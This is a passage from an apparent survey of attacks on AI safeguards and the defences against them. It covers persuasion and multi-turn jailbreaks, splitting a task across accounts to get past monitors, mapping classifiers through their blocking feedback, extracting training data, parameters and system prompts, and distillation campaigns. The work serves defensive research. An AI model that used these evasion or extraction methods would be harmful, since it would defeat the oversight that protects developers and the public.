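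These results describe low-effort attacks on a wide range of requests. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed hours to obtain material that developers had worked hard to block, and a search that stops after three steps can't show what hours of expert work would add.

### Persuasion without any search

Persuasion requires no technical skill, so even a small effect matters. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, measured the effect with pairs of prompts that were similar in length and tone, only one of which used a classic principle of persuasion. Across 126,000 conversations with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, persuasion raised compliance with requests for help making regulated drugs from 35.3% to 51.3%.

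The largest effect came from commitment, where the user makes an easier, related request before the real one. This raised compliance from 47% to 83%. It is a short form of escalation, because the model's first answer is part of the conversation when it responds to the second request. Praise had one of the smallest effects, raising compliance from 19% to 26%, and the models sometimes identified the flattery in their written reasoning.

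The 16-point average probably overstates how much persuasion would affect a well-guarded request. Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose drugs that the models neither always refused nor always helped with, which left the most room for persuasion to change the response. They also tested the smaller, cheaper models in each company's range. Their result shows that persuasion can tip borderline decisions, but not that a friendly tone would get a model to give instructions for a biological weapon.

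### Escalation over several turns

*MultiBreak* (2026) compared automated single-message and multi-turn attacks on the same harmful aims, and the multi-turn attacks exposed failures that the single messages missed. *M2S* (2025) cites earlier work in which people jailbroke models over several turns on more than 70% of test requests, while automated single-message attacks had success rates in single digits. That comparison is less fair, because people may simply have been better attackers than the programs of the time.

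Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the reported success comes from the attacks themselves. They ran five multi-turn methods on 159 harmful requests, first with up to 50 exchanges per request and then with up to ten, and checked the answers with three judges. A method called Chain of Attack initially seemed to succeed against GPT-5 on 81.1% of requests. With at most ten exchanges and agreement from all three judges, the figure was 11.3%. Crescendo, a simpler method that steers the conversation a little further at each turn, fell only from 24.1% to 18.3%. Much of Chain of Attack's apparent lead therefore came from more exchanges and more lenient judging.

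Some methods seem to remain more effective because they use feedback from the target. The two strongest, Crescendo and X-Teaming, write each message after reading the previous reply, while the other three plan their messages in advance and revise them if problems arise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced Crescendo's message-writing component with another method's, its success rate fell substantially. Changing how it retried or restarted had less effect.

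Testing with a fixed sequence of questions may underestimate the risk. *Automating Deception* (2025) used a five-turn script. Including the conversation history raised attack success against GPT models by up to 32 percentage points, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly immune. Zhang and colleagues later used Crescendo against its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, and succeeded on 73% of requests. The two studies used different requests and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

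### What a jailbreak costs in answer quality

An attacker who gets past every safeguard may still get a bad answer. A model that has to decode a question, work out the answer and then encode it can make mistakes at any stage. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax.

Cunningham and colleagues measured how much accuracy Claude Opus 4 lost under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer. They used GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions with four options each, and let the model reason before choosing. Its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack left the model only slightly better than chance. The second left it with about two-thirds of its original score, which might be enough to help someone who can check the answers. Cunningham and colleagues worry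 about this difference because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found that more capable models did not lose less answer quality when jailbroken, and that an attack's success rate did not predict how much it harmed the answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller losses in more capable models. The study covered 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers, on five Claude models. Averaged over five tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible.

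The newer result is the better guide to current systems. Opus 4.6 is much stronger than the models in the 2025 study, and Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They found that stronger models could decode ciphers that weaker ones could not. But their tests were mostly short multiple-choice questions, and performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary experiment on a longer, multi-step task, Opus 4.6's performance fell by 40% on average, so an attacker with a complicated project may still get substantially worse results from the model.

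The loss of ability also varies by attack family. Elaborate ciphers cause the largest loss, while every model above Haiku 4.5 loses less than a tenth of its score under role-play and other attacks in ordinary language. An attacker who succeeds with ordinary language therefore gets nearly all of these models' ability. An automated search can also find text that misleads the classifier without changing the question. Zhu and colleagues report that the strongest attack of this kind evaded Anthropic's classifiers on 92% to 100% of harmful biology prompts and reduced the model's ability by less than 5%. They advise developers not to rely on lost ability as a safeguard.

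### Which families have faded, and on which models

Fixed attacks, which don't adapt to the target's replies, have lost the most effectiveness, but only against some companies' models. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested fixed combinations of their building blocks on four leading models. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five areas covering weapons and cyberattacks. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 18 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations chosen by experts, 385 were universal on Grok and 231 on Gemini. No combination in either test was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

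These zeros apply only to fixed attacks, since the UK Institute has jailbroken GPT-5.6 and Franco's tree search got harmful answers from Fable 5. The evidence on splitting and disguised output is harder to interpret because it comes mainly from Anthropic's tests of its own safeguards. Anthropic's newer classifiers, which read each answer alongside its question, blocked most of the ciphers that Zhu and colleagues tried. A few complex ciphers still got through on 52% to 92% of prompts, but they reduced the model's ability by about a third.

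The ranking of families changes between models because developers have strengthened different layers. A cipher can work well against a model with weak filters and fail completely against one whose classifier recognises it. Even the order of the two best escalation methods in the tests by Zhang and colleagues depends on the model. X-Teaming succeeded on 32.7% of requests against GPT-5 and Crescendo on 25.2%, but against Claude Haiku 4.5 X-Teaming succeeded on only 0.6% and Crescendo on 21.4%. Zhang and colleagues combined parts of the two into an attack that did best on 19 of 21 models. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, both Claude models.

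The role a company gives a model also affects how well it resists attacks. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) tested the same attacks on seven models under different roles and instructions. Success rates rose substantially in some cases and fell in others.

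## What can an attacker gain by working slowly across many queries, sessions and accounts?

An attacker with more time can spread her work over many conversations, none of which looks like an attack, and a filter that judges one interaction at a time can miss it. She can divide a harmful task into questions that each look harmless, or send a long series of test requests and learn from the refusals what the filter blocks.

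A customer of the novel assistant might ask in separate sessions which character inherits the house, who was abroad in chapter nine and whose trial opens the sequel. A reader who has lost her place could ask any of these questions, but the answers together identify the murderer. Another customer might map the filter by sending thousands of versions of the forbidden question and noting which ones get through, since the filter handles each version the same way no matter how many came before it.

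Mapping produces a huge number of blocked requests, whereas a divided task may need only a dozen requests and no refusals. A defence that works well against mapping can therefore be useless against a divided task. (Attackers also use mass queries to copy a model, which is a separate problem.)

### Dividing a harmful task

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much an attacker gains by dividing a task. They assumed the attacker runs a weak model without safeguards on her own computer and has access to a strong model with safeguards. The weak model splits the task into harmless-looking questions, the strong model answers them, and the weak model combines the answers. They needed questions that weak models got wrong and well-guarded models refused. Of 4,800 candidates, only 50 biology questions qualified, along with some on cybersecurity.

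GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly and 18.7% under the best jailbreak. The divided attack got 50.6% right. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which answered most of the questions even when asked directly, the best jailbreaks scored 88.7% and division scored 82.0%. Division therefore seems most useful against models that are hard to jailbreak. The 50.6% probably includes some luck, because the weak model could guess its final answer to the multiple-choice questions, while a refusal from GPT-5 counted as a failure. The gains on cybersecurity questions were smaller.

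Some of the attacker's gain comes from keeping conversations separate. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, gave nine models the same pieces of two harmful tasks in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in a new session for each piece. The average success rate was 18.7% for the single message, 26% for the conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. Separate sessions made no meaningful difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. An attacker could also divide a task among different companies' models, so that no single company would have the whole task in its logs. Isak and Dressman did not test this.

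AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, can split an attack into harmless-looking parts themselves. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) gave hard hacking exercises to gpt-oss-120b, which could solve none of them alone. It solved 36.7% to 40.0% of them when it directed copies of the stronger GPT-5.2, each given only a narrow task that looked like ordinary engineering. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks.

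Real attackers already work this way. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, against thirty targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

### Mapping what a filter blocks

In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated search had defeated two deployed classifiers using only feedback on whether each input was blocked. The search took about 660,000 queries and cost roughly $330 against Anthropic's classifier, and took about 800,000 queries and cost roughly $210 against OpenAI's.

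The search was cheap to run but hard to design. The Institute took months to develop it, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the Institute's help. The Institute withheld some details, and both companies have since added protections against this particular attack. The testers' accounts were exempt from bans, and bans would probably have stopped the search early on ordinary accounts.

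UK AISI doubts that better classifiers alone can stop this kind of search and recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

### How many accounts and how many days?

The prices above exclude accounts, which could cost much more than the queries. Suppose an attacker needs 660,000 queries, the filter blocks and flags half of them, and the developer suspends any account that collects ten flags within seven days. Each account can then collect nine flags a week without being suspended, so 330,000 flags require about 36,700 account-weeks. That would take about 700 years with one account, 257 days with a thousand, or 26 days with ten thousand. Even if a new account cost only a dollar, ten thousand of them would cost about thirty times as much as the queries.

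The developer can slow the attacker further by suspending accounts sooner, but will then suspend more innocent people. The last column of the table assumes a busy, harmless user who sends 500 requests a week, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being flagged by mistake.

| Suspension after | Time with 1,000 accounts | Time with 10,000 accounts | Busy harmless users suspended each week |
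|---|---|---|---|
| 10 flags in a week | 257 days | 26 days | Practically none |
| 5 flags in a week | 578 days | 58 days | About 1 in 5,800 |
| 3 flags in a week | 1,155 days | 116 days | About 1 in 70 |

The thresholds and error rates here are invented, and real mistakes are spread less evenly across users. A pharmacology student might be flagged every day while most people are never flagged.

Linking accounts slows the attacker without making the rule stricter for people who have only one account. If the thousand accounts share a hundred payment cards and the developer counts flags per card, the attack takes seven years instead of 257 days. Keeping flags permanently also helps, because each account could then collect only nine flags in its lifetime. The attacker would need about 36,700 accounts, however long she waited.

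None of this stops a divided task. If twelve harmless-looking questions produce no flags, one account can ask them all in an afternoon.

### What a monitor can add up

OpenAI's system for GPT-5 resembles the flag-counting rule in the example. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the system sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends requests rated high-risk gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model.

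Detecting a divided task requires combining much weaker evidence. Brown and colleagues found in 2025 that a standard classifier was only slightly better than chance at recognising the individual questions of a divided task. They then kept each user's 30 most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranked a harmful case above a harmless one, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. Judging prompts together raised one large model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, but a smaller model trained on these attacks improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. False positives rose substantially when an attacker mixed in many harmless questions.

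Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps a checklist of the components of a harmful project that each user has obtained. Experts write the list in advance, and a language model ticks off the components that appear in the assistant's answers. For the novel assistant, the list might include the motive, the alibi and the inheritance. Harmless sessions should add no ticks, however many there are, and Magnet flags the user once enough components are ticked.

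Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session alone. A third detector, which kept the 20 most suspicious messages, caught 72.0%. Magnet's lead over the third detector is small for a test of 336 cases, so the main benefit seems to come from looking across sessions at all. A checklist can't detect a project whose components nobody has listed.

Both methods assume that an attacker keeps one account. If she uses a new account for each question, every record stays nearly empty. The monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore compares activity across accounts. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with earlier requests of similar meaning, whoever sent them. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious parts together and decides whether to refuse the new request. This review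 is rare enough that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, this monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attacks while refusing something in 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75.0% at a similar refusal rate. With a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% and the standard one 55%, both while refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would refuse something in nearly 15,000 harmless ones. Attacks probably make up far less than one in a hundred conversations on a real service, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows.

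Six red-teamers who knew how the monitor worked spent two months attacking successive versions of it, using 1,159 user IDs. They found ways to delay detection, and the team changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not built to find, because attackers reused versions of the same prompt under different accounts.

### When the developer can't link the accounts

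In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to recognise pieces of the same harmful aim from their text alone, without using account information. It detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. A later study with the same lead author, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested TwinGate again and found that it stopped no attacks at the settings that met the study's limits on refusing harmless requests.

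The two tests differed mainly in their harmless traffic. The first took harmless requests from general collections of instructions. The second added people who wanted exactly the same pieces of information as the attacker but had no harmful project. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that analysing the requests alone cannot solve the problem these users create. Suppose three accounts ask the three questions about the novel. They may belong to one customer who will combine the answers, or to three strangers. The developer sees the same requests in both cases, so any rule based only on them must treat both cases alike.

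The developer can still stop the attack by refusing one of the questions, but this also turns away harmless readers who ask it. Suppose that for every attacker, 40 harmless readers ask the first question, 25 ask the second and 10 ask the third. Refusing the third turns away the fewest harmless readers. More generally, if stopping every attack means refusing D harmless requests and the developer is willing to refuse only B, the attacker's lowest possible success rate is 1 − B/D. A developer willing to refuse only two of the ten harmless requests can therefore stop at most a fifth of attacks.

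This formula assumes that the attacker tries only once and that her accounts look no different from anyone else's. In Sun and colleagues' data, stopping every attack under those conditions meant refusing 17.54% of harmless requests for the same pieces. If harmless users kept returning under recognisable accounts while attackers appeared under new ones, that share fell to about 0.80%, because the developer could be stricter with newcomers. But retries removed most of this benefit. With refusals of harmless requests held at 1%, attacks succeeded 37% of the time after two attempts and 92% after sixteen.

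The study tested nine defences on 91 programming tasks, allowing each defence to refuse at most 1% of harmless requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None reliably stopped attacks within those limits. This included one that was given the exact piece each request would provide, so understanding the requests better would not have been enough.

These results are a strong argument against relying on text alone, but how serious the problem is depends on how many people want the same pieces for harmless purposes. Many programmers need common functions, but few people may ask about a specialised step in growing a pathogen, so refusing to help with that step would turn away fewer harmless users and might be more practical. When harmless requests for the same pieces were as rare as the attacker's own, one defence reduced the attacker's success on unfamiliar tasks to about 40%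 at the first attempt, though success rose to 84% by the fifth. The tasks were synthetic, and public data do not show how often harmless users and attackers request the same pieces in real traffic.

To do better, a developer needs evidence about who is sending the requests. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints and IP addresses, which are harder to replace than a username. Identity checks make each new account harder to obtain, and switching between accounts may itself look unusual. None of this evidence is conclusive. Thousands of students may share one university IP address, and a criminal may buy a separate stolen card for every account.

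Attackers are harder to track when they reach a model through another company's app. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that these companies attach a scrambled version of each user's name or email address to that user's requests, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without knowing who they are. This is optional, and without it an attacker can hide among the app's other users, and her misuse can get the whole company cut off.

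### How long should a developer keep the records?

A monitor can only connect queries that the developer has kept. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it required 30-day retention of customer data, including from businesses that normally allow none. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the policy has "real costs for us with customers" and defends it as a way to study and stop jailbreaks. Thirty days should be enough to catch an attacker who works quickly. But if the monitor has no older data, someone with ten questions could ask one every 31 days and finish in about nine months, without any two being on record at the same time.

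After businesses objected, Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement in September 2026, less than three months after launch (CX Today, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Under its planned replacement, these customers will keep the records on their own servers or with certain cloud providers. OpenAI is testing a different system, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, without the company retaining the data (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

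These designs protect customers' secrets, but they may weaken the defence. A signal that something is wrong gives staff little evidence for deciding whether a ban is fair or for training a classifier on the attack. Records held separately by each customer are also presumably harder to compare, which would help an attacker who works through several companies. Neither company seems to have published figures on how much misuse its new system catches.

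### False accusations

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if attackers are rare enough. About 95% of Magnet's flags in its test were correct, but the test set was balanced between attacks and harmless cases. If half the cases were attacks, Magnet's scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, on a service where one user in 10,000 is an attacker, Magnet would catch 75 attackers per million users and flag nearly 36,000 innocent people. The real number of false flags might be much lower, because the harmless cases in the test included failed attacks, which are easier to mistake for successful ones than ordinary conversations are.

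Developers therefore have good reason to start with a slower check or a warning, and to ban users only when the evidence is stronger. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice of an extra check does not by itself mean they have broken the rules.

OpenAI has also considered relying less on account history. *Cyber Safety*, which OpenAI wrote for GPT-5.3-Codex, says that people caught by account-level checks can use the Trusted Access programme to regain access. It adds that the programme won't suit everyone and that OpenAI plans to judge individual requests instead in most cases. Judging requests individually would spare harmless users from losing access because of their past questions, but slow attackers benefit most from checks that ignore the past. OpenAI still used account history at the time of GPT-5.6, when it told users that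 extra checks could depend on their recent account activity.

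## What can repeated queries extract about the model itself?

With enough queries, an attacker can try to recover text that the model memorised in training, instructions its developer hid from users, or some of its parameters. Researchers have done all three on commercial systems, usually at low cost and with limited results. An attacker can also copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. This costs far more, and in 2026 it became a subject of dispute between governments.

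### Memorised training data

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. It mostly learns general patterns but also memorises some passages, especially ones that occur many times. A user who gets the model to recite such a passage has extracted part of its training data. A customer who can't get the novel assistant to describe the ending might still get it to recite the last chapter word for word.

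In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted training data from ChatGPT. Its chat training seemed to have stopped it from reciting this data, but they found an odd, repetitive instruction that made it stop responding conversationally and produce training data about 150 times as often as in normal use. They recovered over 10,000 distinct passages for about $200 in queries.

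The researchers didn't have OpenAI's training data to check against, so they searched for each output in a large collection of web text and counted only long exact matches, which are very unlikely to be coincidences. This method misses memorised text that isn't in the collection, so the true number of memorised outputs was probably higher. The attacker had little control over which passages came out, which makes the attack a poor way to find a particular person's medical record. Without a copy to compare, the attacker also couldn't tell a real record from an invented one.

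OpenAI later blocked that instruction, but the memorised text was still in the model. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from a jailbroken Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 77% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which needed no jailbreak. They recovered only 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue, so this doesn't show that it had memorised less. All three models are now old, and a famous novel is about the easiest text to extract because so many copies and quotations of it exist.

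### The model's parameters

At each step, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h. The model's last layer multiplies h by a table of parameters, W, to produce z, a list of scores with one for each word in the vocabulary (z = Wh).

The scores leak information because the hidden state h is much shorter than the list of scores z. If h held only two numbers, every list of scores would be a weighted sum of the same two columns of W, so an attacker who had seen two different lists could normally build any third one from them. If h holds 2,048 numbers, she needs 2,048 lists. She therefore collects more lists than she expects to need and counts how many are linearly independent, which gives her the size of h. She can also recover W from the lists, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

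Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20, they recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, whose hidden states hold 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden-state size of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the hidden-state sizes.

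Besides the model's text, the attack used two features of the interface. Customers could see the probabilities of the most likely words, and they could push any word into that group. The simplest remedy is to stop customers from combining these features, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces after the researchers warned them. The attack recovers only the last layer, because earlier layers lack its simple structure. A thief would need the rest of the model to run a copy, and nobody seems to have published a way to recover the rest of a commercial language model through its interface.

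### Hidden instructions

A system prompt is text that a developer, or a business using the developer's model, places before every conversation. It might tell the novel assistant to be polite and never reveal an ending. The model reads this text together with the user's questions, so it can repeat it like any other part of the conversation. A few queries may be enough to extract it.

An attacker who extracts a system prompt can't easily tell whether it is real, because a model can also invent a plausible one. In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2024) compared the results of several attacks on the same prompt. If five differently worded attempts all return the same rule, the rule is probably real. A red team employed by the developer can check the extracted text against the original.

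Developers disagree about whether to prevent system prompt extraction. In its account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic puts techniques that reveal the system prompt out of scope. It doesn't regard them as a cybersecurity risk or intend to prevent them, and it publishes its own system prompts. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model to resist requests for its system prompt and counted a leak as a failure.

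Much of the disagreement depends on whose prompt is extracted. Anthropic loses nothing when a user extracts text that it has already published. A small company that has spent months refining its prompt could lose that work to a competitor, and a careless company might have put a password in its prompt. If the novel assistant's prompt lists every ending for the model to avoid, one leak could reveal them all.

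Anthropic's view seems right for ordinary rules of behaviour. A safeguard that stops working once people read its rules was already weak, although reading them saves an attacker some guessing. Secrets are better kept out of the prompt, because refusal training cannot make it a safe place for them. A red team that extracts a prompt should therefore report what was in it and what an attacker could do with that.

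### Copying abilities through distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when someone distils another company's model without permission.

A rival bookshop could ask the novel assistant a million questions about plots, styles and characters, then train its own assistant on the replies. It would never have to ask a forbidden question. Each reply would be an example of a good answer, and the rival's assistant needn't have any rule about endings.

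Replies that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful to the attacker, because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and how much computing power is available to train it. Distillation is therefore impractical for someone with only a laptop, and the companies accused of it are AI developers.

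An attacker can measure how much the copied answers helped by training one student model with them and another without them, then giving both the same tests. Outsiders have a harder time telling whether a model was trained on copied answers, since two models may write alike for other reasons.

The safety worry is that the student model acquires the original model's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that, in the company's own research, distillation could help a student achieve dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contained little about those subjects. If so, a filter that blocks only dangerous topics would not prevent the transfer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion, so independent replication would make it more convincing.

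### The campaigns reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services, which resell access through large pools of accounts. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of other customers.

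By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic had by then disrupted campaigns from seven Chinese companies, and gave totals for five of them.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
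| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

These totals are not counts of training examples. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research and engineering. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, showed them Claude's replies and saved at least part of the exchanges for training.

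In February, Anthropic described repetition as one of the main signs of distillation. Its example was a request for careful data analysis, sent in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. Some of the request details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

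Requests from real customers are presumably harder to spot because they are as varied as other traffic. Some companies can avoid querying Claude at all. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations.

On 30 September, OpenAI reported a campaign targeting its models' hidden reasoning. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found related activity across more than 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot.

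### How strong is the evidence?

The accused companies have said little. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request in October. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation.

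The US government has taken the American companies' side. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and the FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation, so it is weaker confirmation than an independent one would be. The agencies also seem to have got some dates wrong. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

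Anthropic's account is detailed enough that large-scale collection of Claude's answers seems very likely, although outsiders can't inspect the logs. It is much less certain how much those answers improved the Chinese models, because only the accused companies have the training records needed to settle that.

### What the defences can do

A rate limit caps how many queries one account can send. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account, and a strict limit would have reduced that volume. Xiaomi's campaign averaged about 13 per account per day. No developer could set a limit that low without losing ordinary customers, so developers have to catch a campaign like Xiaomi's by linking the accounts.

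Banning accounts one at a time doesn't achieve much either. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to the organisation behind them before acting, and asks some suspicious users to verify their identity.

Developers can also make each answer less useful to a copier. Claude summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. However, outside researchers showed in 2026 that attackers could recover hidden reasoning from several companies' models, as The Stack's *Stolen valor* reported. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend going further and subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. This is riskier than blocking them, because a customer suspected by mistake may rely on the worsened answers without realising it, whereas a blocked customer can complain.

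A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, too faint for readers to notice. It can help to prove copying, though it doesn't prevent it. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that a student model trained on watermarked text picks up traces of the pattern. With access to the student's weights, they could detect these traces with high confidence even if only 5% of its training text carried the watermark. A copier might remove most of the pattern by having another model reword the answers before training on them.

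Anthropic's strongest claim concerns a classifier trained to recognise attempts to extract reasoning. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports a fall in harvested data of around 90 to 99 percent. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the reasoning tokens that distillers extracted. The figure therefore applies to reasoning, and a rival could still train on Claude's ordinary answers.

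Even a 90% cut would leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as all three companies collected in the February case. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 million, ten times DeepSeek's total in that case. Anthropic also says that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, so losing 90% of the data might reduce the benefit by less than 90%.

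Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out that the result also rests on Anthropic's internal evaluations. If Anthropic counts only the extraction it notices, the figure will look better as attackers learn to hide. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences.

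The defence also affects honest customers. Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests to make repeated probing expensive. A few customers will therefore be charged for legitimate requests that were blocked. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that used Claude.

### Testing the defences against copying

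One of the campaigns is a useful model for red teams. Anthropic describes a company that sent over 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. A tester who reported only the average success rate of the test requests would have rated the defence as excellent.

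A realistic test would give the red team a budget, a supply of accounts that the developer may ban, and time to reuse whatever gets through. The developer would record how long it took to notice the campaign and how much data the red team had collected by then. It would also run the same detectors on heavy but honest users, such as programmers whose software sends hundreds of similar requests a day.

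To find out whether the stolen data is useful, the testers have to train a student model on it. They can compare that student with one trained on the same amount of freely available data, and repeat the comparison with the defence switched off. This is expensive, but counting blocked requests can't show whether the requests that got through were enough to train a useful student.

The test should also cover the developer's older models. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities but gave up after the safeguards degraded its attempts. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

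## How much protection does each layer of defence add?

Suppose an attack has to pass three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three miss the same attacks, 10% get through, and the second and third safeguards add nothing. If no attack fools all three, none get through. Each safeguard's miss rate is the same in all these cases, so a developer can't work out from those rates alone how well the three work together.

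Even a small shared weakness greatly reduces the protection from layering. Suppose 1% of attacks fool every layer, and each layer also makes independent mistakes that bring its total miss rate to 10%. About 1.07% of attacks then get through, more than ten times as many as if all the mistakes were independent. The developer of the novel assistant could create such a weakness by training every safeguard only on English questions. A question in Welsh might then fool all of them.

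These percentages also assume that the attacker picks attacks at random. An attacker who learns which attacks belong to the shared 1% will use only those, and they will all succeed. To find out how much a layer adds, a developer needs to know what share it stops of the attacks that get past the other layers, preferably when the attackers know it is there.

### Adding classifiers to a trained model

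In automated tests of its first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic found that 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the model without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. The classifiers therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that got past the model's refusal training.

That figure doesn't reflect the attacks Anthropic's testers found later, which split up the request or disguise the answer. These attacks worked because the input classifier read only the request and the output classifier read only the answer.

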